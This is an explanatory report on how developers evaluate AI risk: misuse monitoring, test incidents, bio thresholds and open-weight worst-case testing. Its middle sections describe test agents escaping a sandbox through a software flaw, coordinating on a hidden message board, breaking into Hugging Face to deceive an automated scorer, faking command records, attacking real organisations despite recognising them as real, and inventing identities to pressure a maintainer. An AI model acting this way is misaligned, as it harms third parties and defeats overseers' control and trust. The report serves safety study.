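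The catch rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed. Checking accounts at random barely helps when misuse is rare. A random sample of 10,000 accounts from the example would contain, on average, one malicious account. Red teams can open test accounts, imitate known attackers and record how many the detector catches, but they learn little this way about attackers whose methods they don't know.

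Trends are easier to measure, provided the method stays the same. Anthropic says users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that allows searches for software flaws, so it isn't evidence that misuse fell. A developer can avoid this confusion by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a few weeks. The developer also has to consider whether attackers have switched to other models. Anthropic says employees of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

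Monitoring can also show whether predictions made before release were right. Anthropic's tests had indicated that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. In 2026 it discovered that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages about adapting bird flu to mammals with two of its weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The classifiers on its stronger models would have blocked the work. After reading the exchanges, Anthropic judged that the models had mostly given clerical help, which was consistent with the tests. This is weak confirmation, because it is a single case and Anthropic assessed it itself, but a finding of expert-level help would have been a strong reason to doubt the tests.

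Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Threat modellers rarely have even this much evidence about how many capable groups are interested. Murray and colleagues had to ask experts to guess how many attackers AI would attract and how often they would try. Developers could replace part of that guesswork by regularly publishing such counts, along with the number of accounts searched and the share of planted test accounts caught.

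## What if the harm happens during testing?

Developers usually test a model, release it and then monitor how people use it. This order makes sense only if a model can do little harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so neither a release decision nor monitoring customers could have prevented the break-in.

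### From a sealed test to a real company

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. As testers usually do, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but could download software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet on 8 July.

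The agents also used Artifactory to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. (METR is an independent evaluator of AI models.) About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

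Between 11 and 13 July, the agents combined login details that people had left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, collected more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

### What the agents were looking for

Many of the agents had a task that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators did not intend to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

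The agents soon figured out how to generate the correct answers without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject answers obtained that way. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and they searched Hugging Face partly for clues about how it worked.

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, because 97 of the 100 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. METR used AI software to classify the motives and had little time to check the results, so the exact split is uncertain.

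The agents were trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its answer. According to METR, they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what the others were doing, and none of them did.

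### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory during training | An OpenAI team saw some messages and forbidden internet use |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, after taking administrator control of it | OpenAI found the intrusion, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
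| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI, after another alert |

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and announced this the next day.

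OpenAI therefore received its first security alert two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because staff investigating the June alert had already traced it to the evaluation and found the message board.

Investigators also had reason to doubt the agents' records. METR found at least 96 records in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. The cases it found were small experiments, and none concealed the attack. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered output in the records OpenAI gave it, so the two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs. An investigator would want a second log that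 the agent cannot access.

### Breaches and a live test

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

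Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model's reasoning had included the point that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

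An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

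*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). Cyber Daily reports that unusual data transfers alerted AISI on 28 July and that it began investigating within an hour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

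| Tests | Internet access | Targets | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Real | Theft of credentials, code and private data |
| Anthropic, from April | Open by mistake | Real | Break-ins at three organisations |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | Real | None, because the attempts failed |

Testers could study such behaviour without endangering anyone by simulating the internet and the targets too. A full simulation would also make models easier to compare, because testers could give each one the same targets and repeat the run. Even so, the rate of completed attacks combines what a model tends to do with how well it does it:

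P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt an attack nobody asked for in 30% of runs. The older model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%, so the older model completes an attack in 6% of all runs and the newer one in 27%. The newer model is more skilled but no more inclined to attack. Testers can separate skill from inclination by counting attempts as well as successes.

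### Were these just configuration errors?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). This objection has merit. With correct settings, Claude would not have reached anyone outside the test, and a human contestant told that a network was sealed might also attack whatever turned up on it. ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, and the models in all these tests lacked some safeguards that customers' versions have.

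But the same error, an open connection, had different results with different models. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, whereas the internal research model stopped. Anthropic warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models behave better.

The objection is weaker for OpenAI's agents, which got past a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Their instructions had also clearly limited them to the specified vulnerability. AISI's live test had no accidental opening, although Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs.

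An agent can harm a real target during a test only if it has a route to the target, the skill to attack it, and a tendency to do so. Removing any one of these would prevent the harm, so finding a configuration error doesn't rule out a problem with the model's behaviour. Developers have reason to work on both the test setup and the model, because they can't expect every future test to be free of mistakes, and those mistakes do less harm if the model stays within its task.

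### The AI system as a threat actor

After these cases, threat models should include AI agents alongside criminals and spies. An agent has an assigned task instead of a criminal's motive, and a computing budget instead of money. Its access includes every service it shares with other agents. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

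A developer can launch thousands of copies of a model in a day, so even rare breaches matter. Anthropic found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs are independent and that rate is typical, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of including at least one breach. A developer could see no breaches in the trial and still cause several over a year of testing.

OpenAI's agents did not act independently. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the main attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Some also risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal how they behave in a group, and multiplying a single agent's rate of harmful behaviour by the number of agents could badly underestimate the danger.

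Developers therefore need tests of propensity that vary the conditions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had longer to reason, and that harder tasks could have the same effect. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If 20% of agents did this under research conditions, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 20 agents in a batch of 10,000. The result also applies only to that set-up, and researchers often run models without it.

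Propensity can also change during training. OpenAI's review found that agents tried to probe their environment beyond the permitted limits more often as one training run behind the research model progressed. In some cases, training had rewarded an agent that succeeded this way. A propensity result from early in training may therefore be out of date by the end.

In a simulation, a model might attack only because it recognises that the targets are fake. The result would then be a poor guide to how the model would treat real people. That would not make the model safe, because a model can mistake a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it published its package.

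METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should address both, which could take weeks or months.

### Assessing the test before running it

Developers need to know how capable a model is before they can decide how strongly to isolate it during a test, but they run the test to find out how capable it is. One way round this is to assume that a new model will outperform its predecessor, then start with a few agents and short runs.

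The assessment can also cover the design of the test, including whether every task has a legitimate solution, which outside systems an agent could reach if the isolation failed, and who has the authority to stop a run. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. However, some precautions, such as turning on the product's safeguards, would defeat the purpose of a capability test.

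### Monitoring before release

OpenAI previously monitored models' written reasoning mainly when its own staff used the models for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims eventually to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

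This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It reached that conclusion after studying the incident, so the system may do less well with unfamiliar behaviour. Hacking tests are also hard to monitor because most legitimate activity looks like an attack, and the monitor has to determine whether the target is in scope. But a false alarm during testing delays an experiment rather than closing a customer's account, so developers can tolerate more of them than after release.

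All three organisations stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. AISI ended the tests it was running. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym by 20 July. On 23 July it reported that every job using the research model's family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version still running.

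A pause is useful only if the developer finds the cause before resuming tests. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July to repair Artifactory. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the message board mattered. Agents set up a new board the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before each major training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The timing fits the evidence that agents were already misusing Artifactory during training in May. Before training, however, developers can't test the new model, so they would have to rely on results from earlier models and on the protections around the training run, then revise the argument as the new model's behaviour emerges.

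## How is the evidence combined, and what if it conflicts?

When a developer decides whether to release a model, it may have test scores, red-team findings, files on banned accounts and records of what agents did during tests. Developers use these to answer different questions, and some seem to contradict one another. Developers explain how they weigh the evidence mainly in system cards, risk reports and safety cases.

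### Where the findings meet

A system card is a developer's report on one model, covering the tests, the safeguards and the developer's judgement of the risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without extra safeguards, is more than 300 pages long. Sixteen days after publishing it, Anthropic changed the summary's rating of alignment risk (the risk that the model itself behaves harmfully) from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed chapter.

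Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's publicly available models at a given date and some internal ones. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has to acknowledge a significant risk even when rival models make its own contribution small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

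Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion, such as "this system is safe enough to release", and works back to the evidence needed to support it. Anthropic's policy now recommends a similar approach for the whole industry. For example, a developer should make a "strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This standard replaced a set of fixed safety levels, because Anthropic thinks nobody can yet specify in advance which tests and protections will be needed. Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard in all cases, because its decision may depend on what its competitors do.

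### Threshold, argument or estimate

The simplest way to combine findings is to set a capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. When tests disagree, someone has to decide whether one high score is enough or whether most of the scores must be high. When a test is missing, a cautious developer treats the threshold as reached until there is evidence that it hasn't been, while a less cautious one assumes it hasn't been reached until there is evidence that it has. Murray and colleagues object that the threshold approach never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

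In a structured argument, every claim needs its own support. A developer trying to show that novices will not use a released model to make a weapon might claim that novices cannot reliably get past the safeguards, that thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights, and that staff will find and repair new jailbreaks in time. If nobody has tested the repair process, the third claim has no support, and the developer must test the process, add another protection or settle for a narrower conclusion, such as release to vetted users only. If a red team finds a universal jailbreak, the first claim fails, however good the evidence for the other two.

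An argument that needs several claims to be true is weaker than any one of them. If it needs three independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86% (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). The author also chooses which claims to include, and can overlook or omit an awkward one. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment.

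With a numerical estimate, a contrary finding lowers the answer without overturning it. One standard method updates the odds that a model has passed a threshold:

Odds after = odds before × ratio for finding 1 × ratio for finding 2

Each ratio compares how likely the finding would be if the model had passed the threshold with how likely it would be if it had not. In an invented example, the odds that the model has passed the threshold start even, at 1. The model does well in a planning exercise, which is three times as likely if it has passed the threshold, so the ratio is 3. It also fails to produce original ideas, which is six times as likely if it has not, so the ratio is 1/6. The odds become 1 × 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which is a probability of about 33%.

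A test that nobody ran doesn't change the odds. A result that the developer chose not to publish may change them, because the choice itself can be evidence. If the two findings share a source of error, such as the same overgenerous graders, the calculation counts that error twice. Nobody has measured these ratios for dangerous capabilities, so experts would have to estimate them, as they do for risk models of cyberattack.

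Anthropic combines the approaches. It uses thresholds to decide which risks need stronger protection and arguments to judge whether that protection is good enough. It then describes the overall risk in words such as "low", without giving a probability.

### Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic calls its thresholds for these weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

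CB-2 concerns new weapons and stronger teams. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. In Anthropic's example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to complete the whole project without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, who might number in the hundreds. The harm would have to be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The model's effect is compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that a series of small improvements doesn't go unnoticed.

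For CB-1, the automated test results for Mythos 5 were mixed. It scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.56 on questions about virology images, where experts averaged 0.22. On a fourth test it did not reach even the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic still treated the model as having reached CB-1. It explained that the model's performance in expert red teaming, and its strength compared with earlier models, made this the default unless there was compelling evidence against it.

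The strongest evidence about CB-2 came from a planning exercise with a harmless purpose, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without such an expert outperformed all three pairs that had one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

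Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The result fits that reading, since pairs without specialist knowledge would take the top two places one time in five (3 of the 15 possible combinations) if that knowledge gave no advantage. But six pairs are too few to rule out a modest advantage for specialists. Every pair had the model, so the graders estimated the time saved without a comparison group.

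The contrary evidence was that Mythos 5 rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, although it combined published knowledge well. It also tended to go along with a user's plan even after identifying flaws in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

Nobody built and tested the designs. Anthropic listed this among the reasons to doubt that the model had reached CB-2, but an untested design may still work. The company also argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of expertise in both science and AI. That is reassuring about novices, but much less so about the well-funded teams CB-2 is meant to cover, since they can hire both kinds of expert.

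Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Doubt had counted towards treating CB-1 as reached, but it did not lead Anthropic to treat CB-2 the same way. This difference mattered less in practice because the company restricted Fable 5's advanced biology anyway and planned to offer the unrestricted abilities only to vetted users. In September 2026 it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. The restrictions also affected ordinary users, and the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent them to a weaker model.

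Anthropic had also revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the judgement. According to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the revision was meant to match the threat more closely. The changelog doesn't show that the company moved the threshold to suit the result, but changing it shortly before a borderline decision invites that suspicion. Anthropic published a marked-up copy so readers can see what changed.

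### Why four biological findings can all be true

In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

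| Finding | Actors | Model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant help | Well-resourced teams | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Does the model make them faster and more likely to succeed? |
| CB-2 not crossed | Well-resourced teams | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Can the model replace a leading specialist from start to finish? |
| Inconclusive laboratory trial | Novices | Models from mid-2025 | Do more of them complete the laboratory work? |
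| Five misuse cases | Working scientists and the resellers who gave them access | Less capable Claude models with safeguards | Who wants help with risky research, and what do they get? |

The first two findings concern the same actors and model, but one is about helping a team and the other is about replacing its missing expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 10% chance of success alone, 20% with the model and 60% with a leading specialist. The model doubles the team's chances, which is significant help, but it is still a poor substitute for the specialist.

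The laboratory trial is relevant to CB-1, but it cannot justify reversing the decision to treat Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold, because the participants used older models and the range of plausible effects included a doubling of novices' success rate. The tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5 do not include a laboratory trial with novices, which could provide direct evidence on whether the extra caution is necessary.

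Four of the five misuse cases came up earlier, under monitoring: a platform that resold access to virologists, a researcher working on bird flu, and two projects on toxins. In the fifth, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

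These people were trained scientists, several with links to state programmes, so none of them fits the description of a CB-1 novice. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern go to some trouble to use American models, not as evidence that Claude is now bringing a biological attack closer. The cases therefore add to what threat modellers know about demand and access, but they provide little evidence of what Mythos 5 could do for such a team, because none involved a Fable or Mythos model.

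Two findings contradict each other only if they concern the same actors, the same model and the same question. For example, if a controlled trial found that well-resourced teams with Mythos 5 did no better than teams without it, Anthropic would have to reconsider its statement about significant help.

### Why OpenAI released one model and shelved the next

OpenAI treated the lack of proof that GPT-6 Astra was below a risk threshold as a reason to act. In August 2026, before releasing the model, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

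On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, a decision about ability. Some results pointed the other way, such as Irregular's tests, in which Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest tier. But the definition of Critical requires success against a wide range of systems, not all of them, so a model can meet it despite failing on the hardest targets.

To decide whether and how to release Astra, OpenAI needed evidence about its safeguards as well as the designation. Its own red team had found new ways to extract help with exploits, so the company added protections. Its threat model also included attackers who steal vetted customers' accounts, which is a reason to keep the group with full access small. Two days after the designation, OpenAI began to release Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

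AISI's results from the Zero Energy network came three months later, too late to inform the decision, but they can be used to check it. They support the claim that Astra can defeat well-configured systems, but do not show how it would perform against an active security team.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed on different grounds. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is a finding about propensity. Another capability test would have added little to the decision, because OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level with restrictions.

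Refusing dangerous requests and vetting customers can stop people who want to do harm, but these restrictions offer much less protection if a trustworthy customer gives the model a harmless task and the model attacks another company's server to finish it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had strong reasons to take that possibility seriously. To safely release a model that might do this, a developer would have to change the model's behaviour or limit what it can access.

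### Was the risk model wrong about espionage?

Late in 2025, two kinds of evidence about state espionage seemed to conflict. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the yearly damage from the most capable espionage operations. In November, Anthropic announced that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign.

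Before calling the estimate wrong, an analyst should check whether it concerns the same tier of attacker as GTG-1002. The estimate was for OC5, the highest tier on RAND's scale, which covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In Murray and colleagues' scenario, the attackers use malware that keeps changing its form to steal data from a weapons manufacturer. GTG-1002 went after about 30 organisations with ordinary open-source tools and broke into only a handful. From the published description, it looks more like a lower-tier operation, even though it had state backing.

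The match is hard to settle because Murray and colleagues label attackers by the highest level of operation they would carry out, whereas RAND's scale classifies each operation separately, so GTG-1002 could be an OC5 attacker running a low-budget operation. Either way, the only espionage scenario among the nine involved an OC5 attacker, so the risk model had no estimate for a broad espionage campaign using common tools. The case is clearer evidence of a missing scenario than of an error in the OC5 figure.

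The two findings also measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much of the work the AI did, while the risk model estimated yearly damage. A group can automate 80–90% of its work and steal no more than before, if its staff do less. It could also attack many more targets with the same staff, which would raise the damage. Nobody outside the group knows which happened, because there is no record of what it would have achieved without Claude.

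The estimate is still unreliable because the apparent fall in risk came partly from the simulated experts' narrow ranges. Claude tended to invent results during the GTG-1002 campaign, which gives some support to the simulated experts' view that AI tools hinder skilled attackers, but the group kept using Claude.

The Russian-linked group GTG-20006 is a closer match for the scenario, because its AI agents kept rebuilding its malware until security products no longer recognised it. For OC5 espionage, Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave broadly the same chance of success even with a much more capable model. GTG-20006's methods are a reason to doubt that estimate, but they don't refute it, since Anthropic did not measure how many more intrusions succeeded because of AI. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker it investigates. The sensible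 response would be to add espionage scenarios for the lower tiers and ask human experts to redo the estimates with current models in mind.

### Developers as judges of their own evidence

In most of these decisions, the company that wanted to release the model also chose the tests, set the threshold and decided which findings mattered most. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, considers Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Flexibility makes the problem worse, because a company that can adapt its method to each model can choose a method that gives the answer it wants. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

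Self-reporting can still include unflattering facts. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which could have made its models look less capable than they were. Its system card for Mythos 5 sets out the evidence for and against CB-2, so readers can reach a different conclusion, although they can't see any evidence the company left out.

Developers can reply that outsiders test the models too. For Mythos 5, a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte carried out biological red teaming, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded two sets of tests based on unpublished data, which the model could not have memorised. METR's tests supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model was not close to automating AI research. AISI tested the model's hacking skills and its safeguards. Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to report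 a false score or overlook an ability that others can find.

This answers doubts about the measurements well, but only partly answers doubts about how the company weighs them. Dyno's grades cannot settle whether a model that plans like a specialist but rarely has an original idea has crossed CB-2. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides that. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Crossing CB-2 would not by itself make outside review compulsory.

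Anthropic says it wants to make full outside review a regular practice, and it bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. But the reviewers would see the report after Anthropic had drafted its conclusions, which could influence their own. A developer could avoid this by giving reviewers the raw findings on a borderline model and asking for their verdict before they read the company's, much as Murray and colleagues did with their experts.

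## What is left when anyone can download the model?

Anthropic could release a restricted version of Mythos 5 without being certain that the model was below CB-2, because it controls who can use the model's advanced biology capabilities. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, change and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't recall the copies.

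### What the developer loses

| Work | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Capability testing | Still possible, but a worrying result comes too late to stop the release |
| Threat modelling | Still possible, though analysts must assume that attackers have full use of the model |
| Red teaming of safeguards | Loses most of its value, because users can remove refusals and leave out filters |
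| Monitoring and bans | Cover only the developer's own service |
| Repairs | Reach only the users who choose to install a new version |
| Threat intelligence | Loses the developer's account records, but keeps evidence from victims, malware and hosting companies |

Refusals are part of the model, so they come with the download, but users can train them away. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* (2024) cites a study in which removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 cost $200. Filters are separate programs, and users can run the model without them. Criminals have no reason to install filters or monitoring, but a bank that uses an open model may have to supply its own, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

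Two Meta releases in October 2026 illustrate the difference. Meta could not rule out that its closed Muse Wonder models, without safeguards, would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). If Meta published the weights, attackers could remove the safeguards, so Meta could no longer rely on the lower rating.

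Meta instead published the weights of a less advanced model, Muse Spark Open. It gave this model extra safety training for use outside its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The training may deter a casual user but not someone willing to retrain the model. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

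The developer's tests also don't cover copies that other people have altered. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery gave a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Users can check a digital signature to confirm that they have the original file, but only if the developer signed it.

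### Testing for the worst case

Since the developer can do little after release, its tests beforehand have to cover what the model could do after attackers modify it. In worst-case testing, the developer's staff act as determined attackers by training the model further, then measure what it can do.

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the larger model to its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

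*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first reduced the open-weight model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

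They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, so it served as a reference point.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower on OpenAI's other tests. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given the others the same further training, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

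The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and neither model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges would take 367 attempts at each one. Making that many attempts might be practical on a private copy of some software but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

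OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The researchers thought gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data used in training, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Leaving out dangerous knowledge is one of the few protections that could still work after release.

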